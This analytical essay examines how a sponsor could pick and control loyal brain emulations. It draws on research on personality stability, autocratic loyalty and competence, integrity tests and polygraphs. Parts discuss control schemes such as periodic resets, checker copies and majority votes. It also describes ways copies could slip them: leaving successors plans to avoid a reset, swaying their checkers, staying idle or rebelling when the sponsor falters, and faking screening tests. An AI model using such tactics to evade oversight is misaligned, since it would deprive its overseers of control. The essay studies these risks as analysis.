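Individuals can change a lot even when scores on a trait are highly correlated over time. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a candidate is two standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation over 20 years is 0.92, the candidate has about a 2 percent chance of ending up less than one standard deviation above the mean. If it is 0.83, the chance is about 12 percent.

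Correlations also miss any change that happens to everyone. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, studied average levels in eight long-running surveys with 166,971 participants. Average conscientiousness was about half a standard deviation higher at age 90 than at 15, but its rises and falls in between added up to 1.9 standard deviations. The importance of religion moved the least of the 32 characteristics they compared, with rises and falls that added up to just under 1. This may be only limited reassurance for a sponsor that wants religious commitment, because an average can stay still while some people convert and others lose their faith. Wright and colleagues also asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, and the respondents rated the Big Five traits among the most stable. The long-running surveys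 contradict this, so a sponsor shouldn't put much weight on its own feeling that a candidate will never change.

Loyalty is closer to an attitude than to a personality trait. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* followed adults over about ten years and found stability coefficients of 0.73 to 0.80 for their personality traits. Their political attitudes were often more stable, and changes in personality did not predict changes in attitudes. So a candidate's personality may stay much the same over a decade while their political allegiance changes, or the reverse.

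Kiley and Vaisey's *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020) tests whether people who change their answers to survey questions have really changed their minds. It uses 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times over about four years. If people update their beliefs, a new answer should last, whereas if they have settled dispositions, their answers should vary around a fixed point and return to it. The results were mixed but fitted settled dispositions somewhat better.

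But four years is a short time. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six much longer surveys to argue that attitudes and values can still change in adulthood, particularly after major transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers have spent too long on whether people change and should measure how much they change. The amount of change is also the more useful question for a sponsor, because becoming an emulation is a bigger transition than any in these surveys.

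All of this evidence comes from people with bodies, families and jobs, and part of their stability may depend on having them. An emulation would lose most of these at once. Running faster than a human would make the problem worse, because a copy at 100 times human speed would experience a century between a sponsor's yearly checks.

### How resets work

The resets that Shulman proposed offer a way round the problem, because they prevent any copy from getting old. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

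1. The sponsor runs the emulation until it has learned the job and settled down, then tests it.
2. The sponsor stores the emulation's state at that point.
3. When there is work to do, the sponsor starts a copy from the saved state and tells it whatever it needs to know that day.
4. The copy works for a fixed time, hands over its results and ends.
5. The sponsor starts a fresh copy from the same saved state, with no memory of the last shift.

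Suppose a copy has a 1 percent chance of serious drift in each subjective year (a year as the copy experiences it). The figure is invented, since nobody knows the real one. The chance that the copy drifts at some point in 30 years is then 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. A year contains about 1,096 eight-hour shifts, so the chance of drift in a single shift is about 1 in 100,000.

A million shifts would still produce about nine drifted copies. The same amount of work would occupy about 30 long-running copies for 30 years each, and about eight of those would drift. Resets therefore hardly change how often drift happens per hour of work, but they greatly reduce how long it lasts. The eight long-running copies would work with changed values for a total of more than 120 years, and the nine short-lived ones for a total of less than 40 hours.

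This is a large improvement if a disloyal copy does its damage slowly, by hiring its friends or slanting its reports, but a smaller one if the copy guards a weapon, because it may need only an hour to do its damage.

The calculation also assumes that drift is equally likely at every moment and independent across copies. If values change only after months of experience, eight-hour copies would do even better than calculated. But if a clever visitor can win over a fresh copy in ten minutes, the same speech will probably work on the next fresh copy. The visitor can also practise, because a guard started from the saved state won't remember yesterday's failed trick and will be ready for it only if told.

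Resets also restore whatever was wrong with the saved state. If the template had a secret grudge against the sponsor, every fresh copy will have it at full strength. The saved state gets out of date as well. A copy that was loyal to one government when it was stored may wake up under another, and will need to be told what happened in between.

### Work that cannot start again every morning

Resetting copies works badly for long research, for command and for any job that takes years to learn. People interested in AI safety have discussed an extreme case of resetting online, as a thought experiment. A scientist with Einstein's ability and Gandhi's ethics runs at enormous speed, with the mission of making the world safe, and is reset after every subjective hour. Each copy can leave notes for the next in a virtual library, but nothing else survives the reset.

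The library keeps growing, so it would eventually take too long to read. If each copy works an eight-hour shift and leaves notes that take five minutes to read, then after 96 shifts the next copy would spend its whole shift reading. Somebody could shorten the notes, but then the copy's view of the world would depend on what that person left out.

The notes can also carry drift from one copy to the next. A copy that has decided it does not want to end could leave its successor a plan for avoiding the next reset. The natural reply is to choose someone who is willing to be reset and will stay willing for at least an hour. Critics of the scheme also pointed out that a scientist with no colleagues might do poor work, and one answer was to reset a whole community together. Others thought the resets amounted to mass murder, even if they might be justified to save everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues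 say that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems.

Taking a new snapshot after each stage of learning avoids the reading, but it lets values drift again. If the sponsor runs an emulation for 30 years and saves a snapshot every year, the newest snapshot has had 30 years to drift. On the figures above, there is a 26 percent chance that its values have changed. Every copy started from it will share any change, so drift that would have made one veteran disloyal could make all the copies disloyal.

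Finnveden and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that the copies with the most experience have the least freedom. For research, the sponsor would first run experiments to find the smallest change to a trusted emulation that gives it the skills it needs. Some copies would then think about the problem for a long time, and copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve each new insight or design. The checkers would not understand everything, but they might not have to, because they could still reject a design with a suspicious feature even if they could not have produced the design themselves.

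The sponsor could also give the same task to several copies and act only if a majority agreed, much as some armed forces require two people to launch a nuclear weapon. If three copies each have an independent 1 percent chance of drifting in a year, the chance that at least two drift is about 1 in 3,400. But if they drift together, for instance because they have all read the same persuasive book, the chance is still about 1 in 100. Copies of one template are so alike that the 1 in 100 figure may often be closer to the truth. Checkers from another template would help, provided the sponsor trusted them as well.

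Checkers can themselves be swayed by the copies they check, since they may have to hear the argument that changed the researcher's mind. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore let even a few worried checkers raise the alarm, and the sponsor would then reset both the researcher and the checkers.

The checkers also need something to compare the researcher with. Each could rely on its own understanding of the sponsor's goals, or the sponsor could keep one authoritative source, such as a saved state restarted to answer hard questions. The checkers would then check that everyone else still intends to follow the source's rulings. Finnveden and colleagues lean towards the central source when the goals are complicated, because a copy that intends to follow it will ask when unsure. A flaw in the source would affect everyone, so they suggest keeping several sources and settling any disagreements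 between them first.

### Telling drift from learning

Suppose a sponsor wants land reform and employs an adviser copied from a lifelong supporter of it. After five years of studying farming, the adviser concludes that breaking up the large estates would cause a famine. It may have learned something important, or its values may have shifted from spending time with landowners. Asking the adviser won't settle which, because people usually approve of the values they have now, and a copy that had drifted would probably describe the change as growing wiser.

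Finnveden and colleagues describe three signs of drift. The clearest is that the new view obviously contradicts values that the original stated clearly. Another is that a less-informed copy hears an accurate summary and is confident that the adviser has broken a rule the copy never wanted anyone to break. The third is that the conclusion depends on something the copies themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments.

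The weak point is the summary given to the fresh copy. If the fresh copy is told only that the adviser, its older self, now opposes land reform, it will suspect treason, but it may come to agree within an hour of seeing the harvest figures. Because good decisions can sound terrible to someone who lacks the background, the fresh copy would need to require very strong evidence before declaring the adviser corrupted.

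For an important decision, the sponsor could start a dozen fresh copies and give each the evidence in a different order, with a different summary. If 11 of them agree with the adviser, the adviser has probably learned something. If they split six to six, its conclusion may have more to do with what it read first. Agreement isn't proof, though, because deceptive evidence can be convincing in any order.

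Finnveden and colleagues say that if the copies can't agree, a cautious institution could choose an option that is not the best but is clearly not disastrous, and keep its copies away from whatever caused the disagreement. Taken far enough, this would mean giving up philosophy or even new technology, and bad values might then stay in force forever. A sponsor also has to decide whether it wants to be told when it is wrong. A government that wants farmers to eat should want the adviser to learn, but a party whose power rests on the promise of land reform may prefer the adviser as it was five years ago.

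### Which jobs need a stable template

A practical test is whether a fresh copy could take over the job after reading a short note. It could if the job were guarding a gate, processing invoices, approving designs or ruling on a single question. These jobs need a good saved state, and in some of them forgetting is an advantage. Shulman suggests that rival powers could let joint inspection teams into their territory if the teams regularly returned to their saved states, because they could not then use what they had seen to help plan an attack.

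For such jobs, it hardly matters how the template would have changed later in life. A 25-year-old revolutionary who would have become a banker by 40 could still make a reliable gate guard, because no copy would reach 40. Each copy would need to be loyal when the snapshot was taken and calm enough to get through the shift.

Research directors, generals and diplomats need a template who is stable over years, because much of their value lies in what they remember. A sponsor could reset a general between wars but not during one. Whoever trains the emulations that the sponsor will save and copy next also needs a stable template, since a change in the trainer's values could end up in every later copy. For these posts the evidence favours someone well past adolescence, and probably in midlife, who has kept the same commitment through changes of job, friends and government. The sponsor would still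 want fresh copies to check the work of these long-running emulations.

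## Competence, and whether loyalty costs ability

A calm and devoted guard is useless if anyone with a forged pass can get by it. Competence has three parts. The first is the skill a template already has when scanned, so a sponsor that needs surgeons can scan a surgeon. The second is the capacity to be trained, because many of the copies will do jobs that nobody had thought of at the time of the scan. The third is judgment in situations that orders don't cover. A guard told to admit anyone with a valid pass should still wonder why the finance minister has arrived at three in the morning with six armed men.

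Extra copies can make up for low skill. If a loyal template works at 80 percent of the speed of the best one available, the sponsor needs 1.25 times as many copies to do the same work, and pays for the extra hardware. Extra copies do much less to make up for poor judgment, since a thousand copies of a poor strategist will mostly recommend the same poor strategy.

### The thousand ablest clans

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects fierce competition among emulations, with the 1,000 most productive clans earning most of the wages and almost all wages falling to within about a factor of four of the cost of running the worker. Members of these clans would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. They would know each other well and discriminate against less common clans, which would make it hard for an obscure template to break in.

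He expects these emulations to be smart, conscientious, persistent, agreeable, outgoing and emotionally stable. He also expects them to be married, religious and early risers more often than people are today, because he thinks such people are more productive. This second group of traits is the least certain part of the forecast, because marriage and religion may make people more productive partly through households and congregations that an emulation would have to rebuild.

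Several of these traits would suit a sponsor, but none is loyalty to anyone in particular. Hanson also expects emulations to behave like people who gain and keep power today, which includes flattering their bosses more and criticising them less. This should worry a sponsor that wants honest advice, because a clan could do very well in the labour market and still be a poor adviser.

Training also affects the choice of template. Because an employer can train one copy and then duplicate it, Hanson expects employers to want trainees whose results vary a lot and workers whose results vary little. If training results followed a bell curve, the best of 100 trainees would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the employer could copy all its workers from that one. A template whose copies usually learn badly but occasionally learn brilliantly might beat one whose copies all do fairly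 well.

He also expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, and later ones to be of young people, who learn better. For posts that last for years, choosing young people conflicts with the evidence on stability, which favoured a template in midlife.

### Why a weak ruler hires a mediocre vizier

Hanson worries that devotion makes a person's mind less agile. Political scientists have studied a different problem, that rulers who want loyalty may deliberately hire less able people. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin gave the standard explanation in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011).

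Their model has a ruler, a vizier and a potential plotter. The ruler decides how competent a vizier to hire. The plotter may be strong or weak, and the vizier must judge which. A competent vizier judges more accurately, so he protects the ruler better from serious threats, but he also knows better when he would gain from betrayal. An incompetent vizier can't tell a winning conspiracy from a hopeless one, and since traitors who fail usually die, he stays loyal.

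In a simplified version, strong plotters always win with the vizier's help and weak ones always lose. A vizier who judges a plotter to be strong will join him if *q* × *a* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × (1 − *a*) × *F*. Here *q* is the share of plotters who are strong, and *a* is how often the vizier judges a plotter's strength correctly. As before, *G* is the gain from betrayal and *F* is the loss if it fails. If *F* is three times *G* and 30 percent of plotters are strong, he betrays the ruler only if his judgment is right more than 87.5 percent of the time.

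If half of all plotters could beat a weak ruler, the threshold falls to 75 percent. If only one in ten could beat a secure ruler, it rises to about 96 percent. A secure ruler can therefore employ quite a shrewd vizier. A weak ruler needs good advice more, but has to settle for a less shrewd vizier.

*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), written by one of the two economists, calls their model a toy model, useful for a rough idea of how things work but not for precise forecasts. Their later paper, *A Theory of Degenerate Autocracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2023), makes the ruler's fears part of a cycle in which repression raises what he stands to lose, and the higher stakes lead him to put loyalty further ahead of competence.

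A selfless copy removes the main reason for the trade-off between loyalty and ability. If no plotter can offer it anything it wants, *G* is zero, and the copy stays loyal however accurate its judgment is. Even a weak sponsor could then choose the most able template available, provided it was really selfless. A self-interested copy is in the vizier's position, and the sponsor would have the same reason to prefer a less able one.

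### Somewhere else to go

*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a subordinate who chooses in each period how loyal to be to a dictator. His choice affects the dictator's chance of survival, so he can be disloyal without joining a plot. He also does another job, such as running the economy. If the dictator falls, a later one may hire him.

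Less competent subordinates are more loyal. A talented finance minister can expect the next regime to need him, so he has less reason to take risks for the current one. Dictators who care a lot about economic performance hire talented people anyway and lose power sooner, while those who give more weight to their own future hire mediocre people more often.

This problem can still arise with copies. A copy can't resign and look for other work while the sponsor controls its hardware, but Zakharov's model turns on what happens after the ruler has lost control. A rival who captured the sponsor's computers would also capture the copies' saved states, and would have most reason to keep running the skilled ones. An able copy that wanted to survive might therefore do very little while the sponsor fell. The sponsor could lock the saved states with a key that it would destroy if it were about to lose,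 but the rival could still keep any running copies going. A copy that doesn't care whether it continues would not be tempted by a job with the next regime.

In a newer model, the threat is the agent himself. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025) point out in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* that quitting a dictator's service may mean prison or death, so an agent's only real alternative to staying may be to try to seize power. In the version they presented at the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026) session, competent agents produce more for the ruler but are also more dangerous. They are more likely to succeed in a coup, and they have more to gain from one because they would be better at holding on to power.

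Rulers in this model choose agents who are neither too competent nor too incompetent. Gehlbach calls this the Molotov Principle in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, after Stalin's capable but not brilliant deputy. A ruler who doubts he could win a contest for power may have no deputy at all. Uganda's Idi Amin, for example, often served as his own defence minister. Very able rulers can risk having very able deputies, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü, who succeeded him as president of Turkey. These examples don't test the model.

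Much of this carries over to a copy that wants to live. If the sponsor controls the hardware and would end the copy for refusing to work, the copy cannot resign, and rebellion is its only way out. The sponsor could make rebellion less attractive by offering a safe retirement. Hanson notes that running a retired emulation very slowly costs very little, but the copy would have to trust the sponsor to keep its word.

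McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, doubt that a strong army has to be dangerous to its government. Soldiers who overthrow their government must then face the enemy it was fighting, so a serious outside threat gives them a reason to stay loyal. The same would hold for guard copies if the enemy would delete the whole clan, but not if it would want to employ them.

### Poor graduates in Argentina's secret police

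Evidence on the trade-off is scarce, partly because loyalty is hard to observe. *The Dictator's Inner Circle* studies it through dismissals of cabinet ministers in postcolonial sub-Saharan Africa. The risk of dismissal rose early in a minister's tenure and fell once he was entrenched. The paper explains this pattern by arguing that ministers become more capable of staging a coup as they gain experience, and that leaders' fears for their own survival can account for much of their governments' incompetence. The pattern fits the theory, but ministers might also be dismissed early because they turned out to be bad at the job.

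The best data on individuals come from Scharpf and Gläßel's *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, which covers all 4,287 officers who graduated from Argentina's army academy between 1947 and 1975. Of these, 152 served in Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit that directed the kidnapping and killing of thousands of people between 1975 and 1983.

An average infantry officer had an estimated 9 percent chance of serving in the battalion if he had graduated at the bottom of his class, and 2.5 percent if he had graduated at the top. But more than nine in ten of the worst graduates never served there, and class rank was a poor guide to which individuals would join. Even a statistical model that also included the officers' backgrounds had a pseudo-R² of only 0.04, where a perfect prediction would score 1.

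Scharpf and Gläßel attribute the result to career pressure. The army forced out officers it had repeatedly passed over for promotion, and officers with poor grades seldom got the advanced training that led to high rank. Secret police work was unpleasant enough to put off officers with better prospects, so it gave the others a chance to stand out. Officers who joined the secret police stayed in the army an average of 16 months longer than comparable officers who did not, and retired at higher ranks. When the unit began operating, officers with poor grades were also more likely to go to the department that carried out the kidnappings.

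This evidence shows who took the work but doesn't measure their loyalty directly. The explanation suggests that they obeyed because they needed the job, and that kind of obedience lasts only while the sponsor is the best employer they can find. The finding therefore establishes that a regime can find willing servants among people whose careers are failing, but not that devoted people are less able. Scharpf thinks the same logic applies in companies and terrorist organisations, according to the University of Copenhagen (2026).

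A short-lived copy has no career to rescue, so this pressure would largely end once the copies were running, but it could still affect who volunteers to be a template. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, which would make volunteering far less attractive than a posting to the secret police, especially for people with good lives. A sponsor that simply advertised for volunteers might therefore attract ambitious people whose careers had stalled, and get copies that were less able and more self-interested than it wanted.

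The organization choosing templates would do better to approach able people itself. A candidate who is willing to give up excellent prospects provides some evidence of both competence and commitment. A brilliant general with a terminal illness might be easier to recruit, but he would provide less evidence of commitment because he would be giving up less.

### Officials who learn because they care

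*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about devotion and ability. In its model, a legislature employs two types of official. Zealots care about policy outcomes, while slackers care only about pay. Any official can work to become an expert, but the expertise, such as knowledge of the agency's records system, is worth much less outside the agency. Other employers also pay more.

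Slackers never make the effort to learn the job, and they leave as soon as they can. Zealots may learn it and stay, but only if the legislature gives them discretion to use what they know. Discretion is a reward that only zealots value. Job security also matters, because an official who may soon lose the post has less reason to master it. The legislature can therefore have either ignorant officials with no discretion or expert zealots who bend policy towards their own views. Gailmard and Patty call the second outcome "politicized competence".

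Suppose that conditions are equally likely to push the result of a policy ten units too high or ten units too low, and only an expert can tell which. If the legislature fixes the policy in advance, it will miss its target by ten units either way. An expert zealot with full discretion will correct for the conditions but aim three units above the legislature's target, and so miss by three. If the legislature limits the zealot to adjustments of at most ten units, the average miss falls to 1.5, because the zealot can no longer overshoot when conditions push the result down. The legislature therefore does better by granting some discretion, even though the zealot will misuse it a little.

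This drawback disappears if the zealot and the legislature want exactly the same thing. Gailmard and Patty consider this unusual, since a legislature has to staff whole agencies and its goals change. A sponsor choosing one template is more likely to find a close match, at least when it makes the choice.

In their model, each zealot also has less reason to become an expert when zealots are more common, because another will probably do it. In a clan where every copy cares equally, all might leave the studying to the others. Taking the snapshot after training avoids this, because only one copy has to study.

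Short-lived copies have no job security, which ought to discourage them from learning. But zealots in the model still care about policy after they leave, so a copy might study hard to help its successors if it expected them to be able to use what it learned. A sponsor that chose zealots and then restricted them with detailed orders would lose much of this advantage.

Devotion can therefore encourage the competence a job requires, even though the vizier's kind of competence can undermine loyalty. The same person may well acquire both kinds of competence, because a zealot who spends ten years learning how a ministry works will also learn how somebody could take it over.

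### When the cause and the sponsor part

If a selfless adviser is devoted to land reform, the adviser's shrewdness helps a sponsor who is carrying out the reform and has no downside. If the sponsor drops the reform, as the president did in the earlier example, a rival can tempt the adviser by promising to restore it, because *G* includes what the cause would gain from a change of ruler.

Threats would also deter this copy less than they deter an ordinary vizier. It cares little about its own ending, so *F* consists mainly of the harm that a failed plot would do to land reform. Suppose this makes *F* half of *G* instead of three times *G*. If 30 percent of plotters are strong, the copy will join a plotter it judges to be strong if its judgment is right more than about 54 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent for the self-interested vizier. Choosing a duller zealot would hardly help,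 because judgment only slightly better than a coin toss would pass that threshold. The sponsor would get worse advice and almost as much risk of betrayal.

Limiting what the copy knows and controls may work better than limiting its ability. According to Scharpf and Gläßel, McMahon and Slantchev argue that rulers should always want skilled guardians but should restrict their resources. Copies make this easier. A vault guard needs to judge visitors shrewdly but doesn't need to know which generals are unhappy, and a reset at the end of its shift removes anything it has overheard. A political adviser can't work this way, because the sponsor employs it to know which generals are unhappy.

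## Vetting people before they are scanned

A sponsor can't reset a political adviser every evening, so it depends heavily on picking the right person. It can test candidates, read their records and talk to people who know them. But it can choose only among those who agree to a scan, and early scans may destroy the brain.

### Who would say yes

In online discussions, some people have argued that the first templates would be unusually tolerant of risk. An early scan would kill the volunteer and might produce a damaged emulation, which would put off cautious people. If the sponsor also planned the kind of experiments that Shulman described, a volunteer would have to accept that most of the altered copies would be impaired. Both conditions favour people who don't worry much about mistakes or about their values changing. A sponsor with no rivals could wait for a careful volunteer.

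The peak-career people whom Hanson expects to be scanned first have the most to lose from a scan that kills them. A sponsor could approach them directly, but they would still have to agree. Suppose it approaches 1,000 suitable people, of whom 100 are reckless. If one in 20 of the reckless people and one in 500 of the others agree, the sponsor will get five reckless volunteers and about two careful ones.

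Psychologists have studied who approves of mind uploading, though nobody has asked people to volunteer for a real scan. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) asked 1,007 adults to read a story about a scientist who copies his brain onto a computer, after which his body falls limp, and to judge whether he had acted rightly. People who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends, approved more. The researchers measured this trait with statements such as "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way". Psychopathy did not predict approval.

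Utilitarian attitudes accounted for part of the link. The researchers measured these by asking how acceptable it is to kill or injure one person to save several. A sponsor looking for Shulman's consequentialists might therefore attract manipulators as well, and these dilemmas would not distinguish the two groups, because both may be willing to sacrifice somebody else. Dilemmas in which the candidate is the one harmed would be more useful. The study gives a sponsor a reason to check for manipulativeness, but it can't show how common the trait would be among volunteers, because it measured approval of a fictional scientist's actions rather than willingness to volunteer.

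*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that people who fear death are more likely to approve of uploading, and that religious people may be less likely to. If volunteers follow the same pattern, those most eager to be scanned may be hoping to live forever, and their copies would make poor short-lived workers. A sponsor that wants religious commitment may find that the most devout candidates refuse to be scanned.

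Scanning the preserved brains of people who have already died would avoid asking anyone to give up their life. But the sponsor could not interview these people, so it would have to rely entirely on the records they left to vet them. People who arrange to have their brains preserved are also an unusual group.

### How rare the combination is

A sponsor filling posts of high trust wants people who are committed to the right object, low in self-interest, stable and competent. If these four traits were independent, the share of people in the top 1 percent on all of them would be 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million. That is about 80 people alive today, including children and people who would never agree. If the sponsor settled for the top 10 percent on each trait, the share would be 1 in 10,000. A country of 50 million people would then have about 5,000 suitable people, compared with probably none or one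 under the stricter standard.

People who score high on several traits at once are more common when those traits are positively correlated. *The number of exceptional people* (Gignac, 2025) simulated 20 million people with realistic correlations between intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability. About 85 people per million were at least two standard deviations above average on all three traits, compared with 12 per million if the traits had been independent. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 0.42 correlation between conscientiousness and emotional stability. Only one of the 20 million simulated people was at least three standard deviations above average on all three traits.

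People who score high on two traits are rarer when the traits are negatively correlated. If the traits are independent, 10 people in 1,000 will be in the top tenth on both. With a correlation of 0.42, about 28 will be, and with a correlation of −0.3, about 3. Nobody has measured how devotion to a cause correlates with quick thinking among the people a sponsor would consider, so it isn't clear which of these figures is closest. If devotion makes minds less agile, as Hanson worries, the correlation would be negative.

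A sponsor has many more suitable people to choose from if it screens only for the traits a post needs. For example, a gate guard who is reset every shift doesn't need a template who would stay loyal for 30 years. If a requirement is independent of the others and only the top 10 percent of people meet it, dropping it makes ten times as many people suitable.

### What a test score is worth

The sponsor can't observe these traits directly, so it has to rely on tests. A test's validity is the correlation between its scores and the trait or conduct it is meant to predict. Suppose 1,000 candidates take a test with a validity of 0.3. The best score among 1,000 people is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average. The top scorer's estimated standing on the trait is 0.3 times that, or about one standard deviation above average, and there is still a 15 percent chance that he or she is below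 average.

Testing more people helps surprisingly little. On a test with a validity of about 0.3, the best of a million candidates would score about 4.9 standard deviations above average, but their expected trait level would be only about 1.5 above. A test with a validity of 0.6 would do as well with about 80 candidates, so a sponsor with a large budget should usually spend it on examining each candidate better before examining more of them.

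The problem gets worse when the sponsor needs several traits at once. If a test has a validity of 0.3, only about 1 in 18 of the people who score in the top 1 percent are in the top 1 percent on the trait itself. Someone who scored in the top 1 percent on four such tests of independent traits would have roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of being in the top 1 percent on all four traits.

A validity of 0.3 is realistic for a single test. For many years employers relied on a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which gave 0.51 for tests of general mental ability. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that most such figures were too high because researchers had overcorrected them. People who have been hired vary less than the people who applied, which makes a test look weaker than it is, so researchers adjust the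 correlation upwards. They had taken the size of the adjustment from studies of applicants and used it on studies of existing staff, which made up about 80 percent of the total. Most of those staff had not been hired on the basis of the test, so their results needed little adjustment.

A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), sets the old and new estimates side by side. The last column below gives a low-end estimate of validity, and in about one setting in ten the validity would be lower than that.

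| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Life-history questionnaire, scored from past results | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Sample of the work | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
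| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

A newer estimate puts the validity of ability tests at 0.23. Some researchers think this downward revision goes too far, partly because ability matters more in complex jobs, and the jobs a sponsor would fill with copies of one carefully chosen person may well be complex. Combining methods helps. Sackett and colleagues found an average validity of 0.47 across every combination of five common predictors.

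The methods near the top of the table mostly assess what people have done or can do in a particular job, while those lower down mostly measure general traits. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same prepared questions, often about how they behaved on a particular occasion. An unstructured interview is more like a casual conversation. Relying on an impression of a candidate formed over a long dinner is similar, and is one of the weakest methods available to a sponsor.

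All of these figures are for job performance, usually as judged by a supervisor. They carry over reasonably well to finding a competent template, since an accurate emulation would keep the person's skills. They are of very little use for predicting loyalty, because a traitor can be excellent at the job.

### Integrity tests and people who lie on them

Integrity tests are more relevant to the sponsor's problem. They cover honesty, attitudes to theft and past misconduct, and employers use them to predict behavior such as stealing and absenteeism. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 validity figures and estimated a validity of 0.41 for predicting job performance.

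Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues found a validity of only 0.15 across 104 studies that met stricter standards, in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (2012). Studies by the tests' publishers gave 0.27, and studies by other researchers gave 0.12. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues replied to critics in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30 percent of the older studies they could obtain had met their criteria.

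For misconduct at work the overall figure was better, at 0.32, but it depended heavily on how researchers measured the misconduct. Validity was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, 0.15 when the evidence came from employers' records, and 0.11 when it came from other people. People who admit to stealing in a survey are probably also willing to give damaging answers on an integrity test, so the higher figure may partly reflect frankness. The lower figures understate validity, because records miss any theft that nobody noticed. A sponsor is most worried about people who would hide their disloyalty from both the test and the employer, and none of these figures shows how well an integrity test would detect them.

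Faking does the most damage among the highest scorers, the group the sponsor will choose from. Suppose 990 of 1,000 candidates answer honestly and 10 are disloyal people who give the answers they think the sponsor wants, which raises their scores by two standard deviations on average. The fakers are 1 percent of the candidates, but they would be slightly more than half of those who score more than three standard deviations above the honest average. Questionnaires are therefore safer for ruling out people with alarming answers than for choosing the person with the best ones. This also applies to the scales of fusion and self-sacrifice, because the right answers are obvious to anyone who wants the job.

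### Ten spies among ten thousand staff

Governments have tried to detect lies with the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, considers a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The example uses a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

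| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail | Loyal staff who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the suspicious setting, only 1 in 200 people who fail is a spy, and the agency has to investigate or lose 1,598 loyal employees. Most of the spies stay with the lenient setting. The council judged both results unacceptable for screening staff.

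Real polygraphs are probably worse than this. The National Research Council found 57 studies good enough to use, and in all of them examiners asked about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. Screening questions are vaguer, such as whether someone has ever revealed secrets, and people may not know whether the truthful answer is yes or no. Some people can also learn to control the responses the machine records, and a serious spy has the most reason to practise.

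Unlike the agency, a sponsor choosing a template needs only one person, so it can wrongly reject thousands. The risk that matters to it is the share of disloyal people among those who pass. Suppose 1 percent of candidates are disloyal, and a test catches 80 percent of them while wrongly rejecting 16 percent of loyal people. Out of 100,000 candidates, 200 disloyal people and 83,160 loyal ones will pass. The test therefore cuts the disloyal share from 1 percent to about 0.24 percent.

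Passing the test multiplies the odds that a candidate is disloyal by (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*), where *s* is the share of disloyal people the test catches and *f* is the share of loyal people it wrongly rejects. Rejecting loyal people has no benefit in itself, but making the test stricter to raise *s* also raises *f*. Under the statistical model behind the council's table, a test strict enough to catch 99 percent of disloyal people would reject about 70 percent of loyal ones. The risk among those who passed would fall to about 0.03 percent, or 1 in 3,000.

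The National Research Council accepted this logic in principle, agreeing that a strict setting makes sense when wrongly rejecting an applicant does little harm, as with a baggage screener but not a nuclear physicist. It also warned against taking the model's numbers literally. The numbers for the strictest settings are the most doubtful, because they depend on how the calmest liars behave, and researchers have studied few of them.

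Wrong rejections also do more harm when good candidates are scarce. A sponsor with 5,000 suitable people can reject 70 percent of them and still have 1,500, but a sponsor with three might be left with nobody. A sponsor that recruits from its own staff also has to keep working with the people it rejects. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the resulting suspensions, some lasting years, badly damaged morale. A sponsor could limit the harm by keeping results secret and telling everyone that it rejects most loyal people too.

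### When a second test makes things worse

Testing again could reduce the remaining risk. If the errors on each test were independent, a second test would cut the risk from 0.24 percent to about 0.06 percent and a third to about 0.01 percent.

But the errors may not be independent. Suppose one disloyal person in ten never feels anxious about lying and always passes. The test still catches 80 percent of all disloyal people the first time, and loyal people still fail at random 16 percent of the time.

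| Tests passed | Risk if all errors are independent | Risk if one disloyal person in ten always passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.17% |
| 5 | 0.0008% | 0.24% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 0.57% |

The second test removes most of the disloyal people who passed the first by luck. Later tests mainly remove loyal people, while the calm liars keep passing. Compared with someone who has passed one test, someone who has passed five is about as likely to be disloyal, and someone who has passed ten is more than twice as likely.

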